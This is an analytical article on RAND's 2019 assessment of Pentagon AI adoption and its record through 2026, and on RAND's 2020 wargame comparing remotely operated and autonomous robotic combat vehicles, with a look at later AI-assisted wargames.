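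Shanahan had sounded more hopeful in September 2019, three months before RAND published its assessment. FedScoop reported that he expected 2020 to be "a breakout year" for fielding AI and pointed to the growth of the JAIC's budget, from an initial $93 million to a requested $268 million for fiscal 2020. His prediction was compatible with RAND's forecasts, because new products can reach some users in a year even if use across the department takes much longer. After RAND published, a JAIC spokesman told MeriTalk that the department had "not been standing still" and had reached some of the same conclusions.

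### How well the evidence supports the report

The JAIC paid for the study, and the study's main organisational proposal was to strengthen the JAIC. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Efforts Disorganized* (2019) called this unsurprising and warned that RAND, though respected for its independence, was not known for challenging the premises of the Pentagon's questions. The team stated openly that it was assuming the premise of this study, that the department needed to scale AI. At the sponsor's request, it left out ethical principles, which an advisory board was already studying.

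There is some evidence that the team was independent. It criticised the JAIC's vague mission and lack of a plan, and offered an alternative that would leave the services in control of their budgets. But its case for a strong central office came largely from industry interviews and research on organisational change, and the team conceded that the Pentagon is more like a large conglomerate than a single company.

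The finding on VVT&E is better supported. It drew on the team's technical expertise as well as its interviews, and in 16 interviews, technical interviewees agreed that reliable methods did not exist. The finding also did little to expand the sponsor's powers.

The forecasts are more reliable about the order in which types of AI will be deployed than about the dates. In 15 interviews, people with technical backgrounds placed enterprise AI closest to deployment and operational AI furthest away, and no interviewee expected operational AI to reach scale first. The five-year intervals, however, followed a planning convention that the team had learned from industry and were not statistical estimates.

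Tarraf and colleagues acknowledged that their sample might be biased, because they could interview only people who were available and willing, especially in industry. They did not interview the intelligence agencies, the national laboratories or other federally funded research centers. They also chose breadth over depth. They coded their notes systematically, but only one person did the detailed coding for each dimension, so there was no second coding to compare it with. The report also contains a minor inconsistency, giving the date of the first government interview as both 27 February and 3 April 2019.

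The unpublished annex is a larger problem, because outsiders cannot check whether the department's spending matched its ambitions. It may also have encouraged an error by Breaking Defense, which took $15 million to be the report's only public figure for AI spending. That figure was the threshold above which projects had to be coordinated with the JAIC. Defense News' *Does the Pentagon have a coherent strategy for AI?* overstated the findings by reporting that the Pentagon had no coherent strategy. The RAND team had criticized the strategy for giving no means of measuring progress.

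### The record to late 2026

The department abolished the JAIC in 2022 and replaced it with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The new office at first reported to the deputy secretary of defense, a higher position than the JAIC had in 2019, when Shanahan reported to the chief information officer. In August 2025 the department moved the CDAO down a level, to report to the under secretary for research and engineering. For responsible AI, the department's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy, the CDAO sets policy and the services and agencies carry it out. This arrangement is closer to RAND's second option than to its first, but there is no evidence that RAND's report caused these changes.

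Progress on planning and staffing has been slow. In an earlier review, GAO found that the department's nine AI strategies and plans did not fully describe resources, investments and risks. The department's newest strategy, from January 2026, calls for metrics of how AI affects military missions, as RAND had urged. The department planned to assign job codes to its AI workforce by September 2026 but said it needed more money. GAO had received no further information by September 2025, so the problem of identifying AI specialists remained almost six years after the RAND report.

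Maven is the clearest test of the forecasts. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, reported that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through the Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran to help generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In 2019 RAND had classed Maven as mission support, a category it expected to be in use at scale between late 2024 and late 2029, so Maven's use in the war is consistent with the forecast under that classification.

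By RAND's four questions, however, choosing targets during a war is close to operational AI, because the tempo is fast, the surroundings are hostile and errors can kill. AI was heavily used in such a role well before the end of 2029, the earliest date RAND had given for most operational AI. One system in one campaign does not amount to use across the department, and the team had allowed for early exceptions. But the team's 2019 account of AI is dated. The team gave translation and sorting documents as examples of progress in language, and did not foresee that one general model could do many tasks, though it did warn that breakthroughs in AI are hard to predict.

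The forecast for enterprise AI is harder to judge. The department had 378 AI use cases in February 2026, by the CDAO's count, but that count does not show how widely people use each one. Kane and Chaudhry argued that without more investment in policy, staff and infrastructure, adoption would stay limited to a few early-adopter offices.

The department has moved quickly on testing, in a direction that could conflict with RAND's advice. The January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of release and allows a Barrier Removal Board to waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by law. Kane and Chaudhry supported removing old barriers but objected that the department had not expanded its evaluation capacity to match. In May 2026, the department increased the number of companies cleared to supply such models to its most highly classified networks from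 one to eight. It then missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects.

The office overseeing responsible AI was also short of staff, with three of its ten authorised posts filled as of February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), which reported on the GAO review. The department's council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the same review. GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI application each. In four cases, respondents said that no requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and in three they did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon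 AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten selected cases cannot represent all 378, but they show that gaps in basic checks persisted.

The underlying science also remained unfinished. In 2025 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications: Opportunities, Challenges, and a Research Agenda*. George Pappas, who chaired the report's committee, works on control theory, formal methods and machine learning for safe autonomy, a combination close to the one Tarraf brought to the RAND assessment in 2019.

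## The wargame with robotic combat vehicles

On 29 December 2020, a year after its assessment of the Pentagon, RAND published a smaller study of AI in weapon systems, the kind of AI that the 2019 team had expected to take longest to reach wide use. Tarraf was the first of its eight authors. The study examined robotic combat vehicles (RCVs), uncrewed ground vehicles that soldiers drive remotely or that drive and fight on their own. Because the Army was still developing its RCVs and they had no combat record, Tarraf and her colleagues ran a wargame with human players.

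Tarraf and colleagues' 2025 journal article presents the work from the 2020 RAND report again. Its abstract describes the same experiment, and a library catalogue lists the article as a preprint in 2024. The article's remark that the Army does not "presently envision" vehicles that choose and attack targets without a human also dates from the 2020 report, so it is not evidence of the Army's plans in 2025.

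### Why a tabletop game

In a wargame, people make the decisions for opposing sides, and rules determine the consequences. Tabletop games about ground combat usually have a map, pieces for vehicles and squads, and tables of engagement statistics, such as the chance that a particular gun destroys a particular vehicle at a given range. Researchers can add a vehicle that nobody has built by specifying how it moves, what it can see, how well it shoots and what can stop it. Tarraf and her colleagues did this with a commercial game, changing its rules and engagement statistics.

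The researchers' first question was how a wargame could include AI capabilities that were still only assumptions. They also wanted to show how the vehicles would perform in fights between US (Blue) and Russian (Red) companies, which are units of roughly 100 to 200 soldiers. At that scale, a player has to decide where individual robots go.

The tabletop format also let players on both sides discuss the robots' strengths and weaknesses throughout, and they changed how they used the robots as a result. The Army was meanwhile studying RCVs by computer. In an experiment at Fort Benning, soldiers sat at screens representing the operations centre of an infantry brigade and fought some battles with RCVs and some without, according to *To help develop robotic combat vehicle, experts at Fort Benning run futuristic...*, published by DVIDS, the US military's media service. That design could show what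 robots add to a brigade, while RAND's game was better suited to finding out how a commander would use a few of them and what complaints the commander would have.

### The scenario and the rules

A fuller account of the games comes from two of their critics. Major Cory Wallace and Kevin Mills worked for Army organisations that were developing the vehicles. In March 2021 Wallace and Mills, in *Soggy Boots on Everest and Robotic Warfare*, quoted the RAND report at some length before disputing what others had concluded from it. The fighting took place in the Baltic states in the 2030s. A Blue rifle company with light and medium RCVs and aerial drones attacked a Red rifle company that was defending a covered and concealed position. Red had conventional armoured vehicles in both games, according to Keller (2021), in *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine...*

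The RAND team called its two games the baseline game and the AI/ML game, after artificial intelligence and machine learning. By Wallace and Mills's account, Blue's robots in the baseline game had a level of autonomy that the Army could already achieve, which the two critics called "augmented teleoperation". Soldiers in crewed control vehicles operated them by radio, under three restrictions:

- a control vehicle needed a direct line of sight;
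- control failed when Red attacked the radio link with electronic warfare;
- each control vehicle could operate only two RCVs.

The last rule kept Blue from massing its robots against one position. In a hypothetical example, Blue has six RCVs and needs three control vehicles, because the game limited each one to two RCVs. If woods block one control vehicle's line of sight, Blue can use only four robots. If Red then destroys a second control vehicle, Blue can use only two, even though Red has not hit any robots. If the last radio link is jammed, Blue can use none.

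Some assumed probabilities illustrate the rules' combined effect. If each control vehicle has an 80% chance of surviving with its line of sight intact, and there is a 75% chance that Red is not jamming, Blue can use an average of 6 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 3.6 robots. The chance of having all six for a combined attack is 0.8³ × 0.75, or about 38%, and the chance of having none is about 26%. If each robot had the same 60% chance of working but failed independently of the others, all six would fail in only 0.4% of cases. Because the robots all depend on remote control, an opponent who can disrupt it can stop them all at once.

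The line-of-sight rule also weakens one of the main reasons for having robots, because a crew that must keep the robot in view has to follow it towards the enemy.

In the AI/ML game these robots became fully autonomous. They could move to good firing positions and detect, identify and attack targets without human intervention. The new rules also covered vehicles whose AI improved their awareness of their surroundings. Tarraf and colleagues based the rules partly on the Army's plans, but the ability to attack without a human decision went beyond those plans. They included it as an example of what might later be technically feasible.

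### What the players did

Remotely operated RCVs had distinct disadvantages, compared with both autonomous RCVs and ordinary crewed vehicles, that an opponent could easily exploit. This is unsurprising given the rules, since Red could attack the radio link or the control vehicles instead of the robots, and crewed vehicles have no such link.

Players used the RCVs as armed scouts, and often explicitly as bait. A hidden defender that fires on an approaching robot gives away its position, but if it holds fire, the robot comes closer and may find it anyway. The attacker can force this choice by risking a machine instead of a crew.

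Soldiers did much the same in live training the following year. At the Army's Joint Readiness Training Center, the resident opposing force sent a stand-in for an RCV down a reconnaissance route. Troops of the 101st Airborne Division fired on it, which revealed their location. The opposing force then called in artillery or mortar fire on them, Breaking Defense (2021) reported. In another mission, two robots and five soldiers blocked a key intersection, a job that would normally have taken a platoon.

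In the training exercise, the bait worked because the side using it had indirect fire ready. Tarraf and her colleagues reported that in RAND's wargame, by contrast, "relatively limited" reconnaissance and indirect fire allowed Red to remain static. Their summary does not specify whose, but they probably meant Blue's, since a defender can stay put when its attacker has trouble finding and shelling it. With more drones and artillery, Blue might have driven Red out of its position and made the fight quite different.

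The robots' usefulness as bait also depends on their price. Keller, relaying a report in *Forbes*, asked whether robots might become too valuable to lose. RCVs are supposed to cost less than crewed tanks such as the M-1 Abrams, which he priced at $6 million. A commander with only a few expensive robots might protect them and so lose much of the benefit that the players found in them.

### Writing requirements from a game

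Tarraf and her RAND colleagues' main argument was that games like theirs, by bringing operators and engineers together, could help to produce "realizable requirements" for the weapons armies buy. Before engineers design a vehicle, the military writes requirements stating what it must be able to do, and engineers turn these into numerical specifications they can design to and test. A requirement can go wrong because soldiers ask for something nobody can build, or because engineers build what it describes and soldiers find the result useless.

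The rule about control vehicles shows how this might work. A player who cannot mass robots against a position may ask for one crew to control four of them. An engineer can answer that this is possible only if the robots find their own way between waypoints. The two can then change the rule and see whether the extra autonomy is worth having. Jamming raises a similar question about what a robot should do when it loses contact. It could stop, retreat to the last place where the radio worked, or continue its orders. An engineer can specify any of these responses, and a player will notice the tactical drawback of each.

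The discussions in RAND's games brought out limitations that engineers should reduce before commanders were likely to accept a system, and capabilities that commanders would need to understand fully to use a system properly. This is decent evidence that a game can raise the right questions. A requirement that began in a game and led to a working vehicle would be stronger evidence for the team's claim, but the experiment stopped well before that point.

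Wallace and Mills wanted requirements to come from soldiers using real vehicles. They pointed to Future Combat Systems, an earlier Army modernisation programme, as a warning of what happens when the Army writes requirements "in a vacuum". They preferred to field robots with the autonomy already available and improve the software in small steps. This approach is compatible with wargaming, which can be done before any vehicle exists. However, players can discover only the consequences of the game's rules, while soldiers using real vehicles can also run into problems that nobody thought to write a rule for, such as a vehicle getting stuck in a ditch.

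### How much two games can prove

Wallace and Mills objected most strongly to the comparison between remote control and autonomy. In *Forbes* in January 2021, David Axe had concluded from the games that an army should choose crewed or self-driving vehicles and avoid remotely operated ones, the compromise between them. Wallace and Mills replied that the rules had almost decided the result in advance. The remotely operated robots had three restrictions, while the autonomous ones, they noted, quoting the report, "never failed to do what the players wanted".

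They had an interest in the answer, since they were working on the vehicles that fared worse. But the objection is sound. The game's rules were meant to reflect some limitations of AI, including its vulnerability to jamming and certain other countermeasures. Even so, a machine that always performs as its commander expects is far more dependable than the deep learning systems that Tarraf had criticised a year earlier. The second game is therefore best read as a test of how commanders would use autonomy if it worked.

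The restrictions on the other side were also assumptions. In May 2021, Army engineers were already field-testing ways to improve the radio links for remotely operated RCVs, according to the U.S. Army's *Army engineers field-test robotic combat vehicle communications* (2021). A link that resists jamming would remove part of the disadvantage that RAND's players exploited.

Wallace and Mills also argued that waiting for full autonomy has drawbacks that don't appear in a single battle. Soldiers would go on doing the most dangerous jobs, such as breaching obstacles under fire, and the Army would lose years in which to develop tactics and collect data. They compared RCVs to the crude night-vision devices of the Vietnam War, which gave the Army experience that it used when better ones arrived. They also thought the date for full autonomy could keep slipping because nobody agrees on what the term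 means. RAND's games were not designed to test these arguments about how an army learns over many years, so their results are not enough to decide whether the Army should buy remotely operated vehicles.

The games also fell short of a scientific experiment. Researchers at Sandia National Labs, a US government laboratory, listed four conditions for an experimental wargame: random assignment of players to conditions, systematic control over what varies, a way to record players' behaviour, and a design that does not bias that behaviour. RAND's participants played both games, and several rules changed between them. If Blue did better in the second game, the cause could be autonomous movement, autonomous targeting, freedom from the two-robot limit, or practice.

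Practice can greatly affect how well players use robots in a wargame. In an Army wargame that Breaking Defense (2019) covered, Captain Belanger led a platoon of 40 people with aerial drones and ground robots. The human players could coordinate all the advanced systems in a single assault only after two or three runs with them. One game with each kind of robot gives players little time to learn how to use either.

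Luck is also a problem, because each game follows only one path through the possible moves and dice rolls. Even if remote and autonomous robots were equally good, and Blue had an even chance of winning each game, it would lose the first and win the second a quarter of the time.

Even a long series of wargames can mislead if it misjudges the enemy. In mid-2022 a group of RAND researchers, including Tarraf's co-author D. Sean Barnett, discussed why Russian forces had performed worse in Ukraine than in RAND's games. Most of those games dealt with the defence of the Baltic states (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023, *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine*). The RCV games also pitted US forces against Russians in the Baltics, so they depended on similar judgements about the enemy.

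The finding about bait is better supported than the comparison of vehicles. It describes what people chose to do, soldiers in live training made the same choice, and the Army's concept already had robots moving ahead of the troops to make first contact with the enemy. The team also showed that a tactical wargame can include assumed AI capabilities. Tarraf and her colleagues proposed making both the gameplay and the representation of AI more realistic in future work, so that the results would be more useful to the people who buy and operate weapons. An obvious first step would be to add rules under which autonomous vehicles sometimes misidentify a target or misunderstand an order.

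### Games about AI and games run by AI

The AI in RAND's experiment existed only as rules on paper, and people made every decision. Other organisations have since used working AI systems to help run a game. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway held one such game, Frontlines of Rasputitsa, on 28 November 2025. It tested how well large language models could apply the rules, help players, control a side and write scenarios, according to the centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025).

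In the first phase, AI played a complete game alone, telling a coherent story but making critical procedural errors. Human players joined in the second phase, where the AI explained the rules well but was less good at applying them accurately. For the third, the staff rewrote the rules in a structured format, and the AI followed them significantly better. These results show how well particular language models work as umpires, assistants and players, which RAND's games did not test. They don't show how a robot would fare against a jammer.

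Worman and Rooney (2025), two RAND political scientists, thought that AI could extend wargaming where analysts have clear measures of success and can check the results by other means. They warned that using AI to impersonate an enemy decision-maker or replace human interaction may produce "a dangerous mirage of knowledge". Human interaction was the most useful part of the RCV games, in which players' arguments over what the machines could do produced the observations about requirements.
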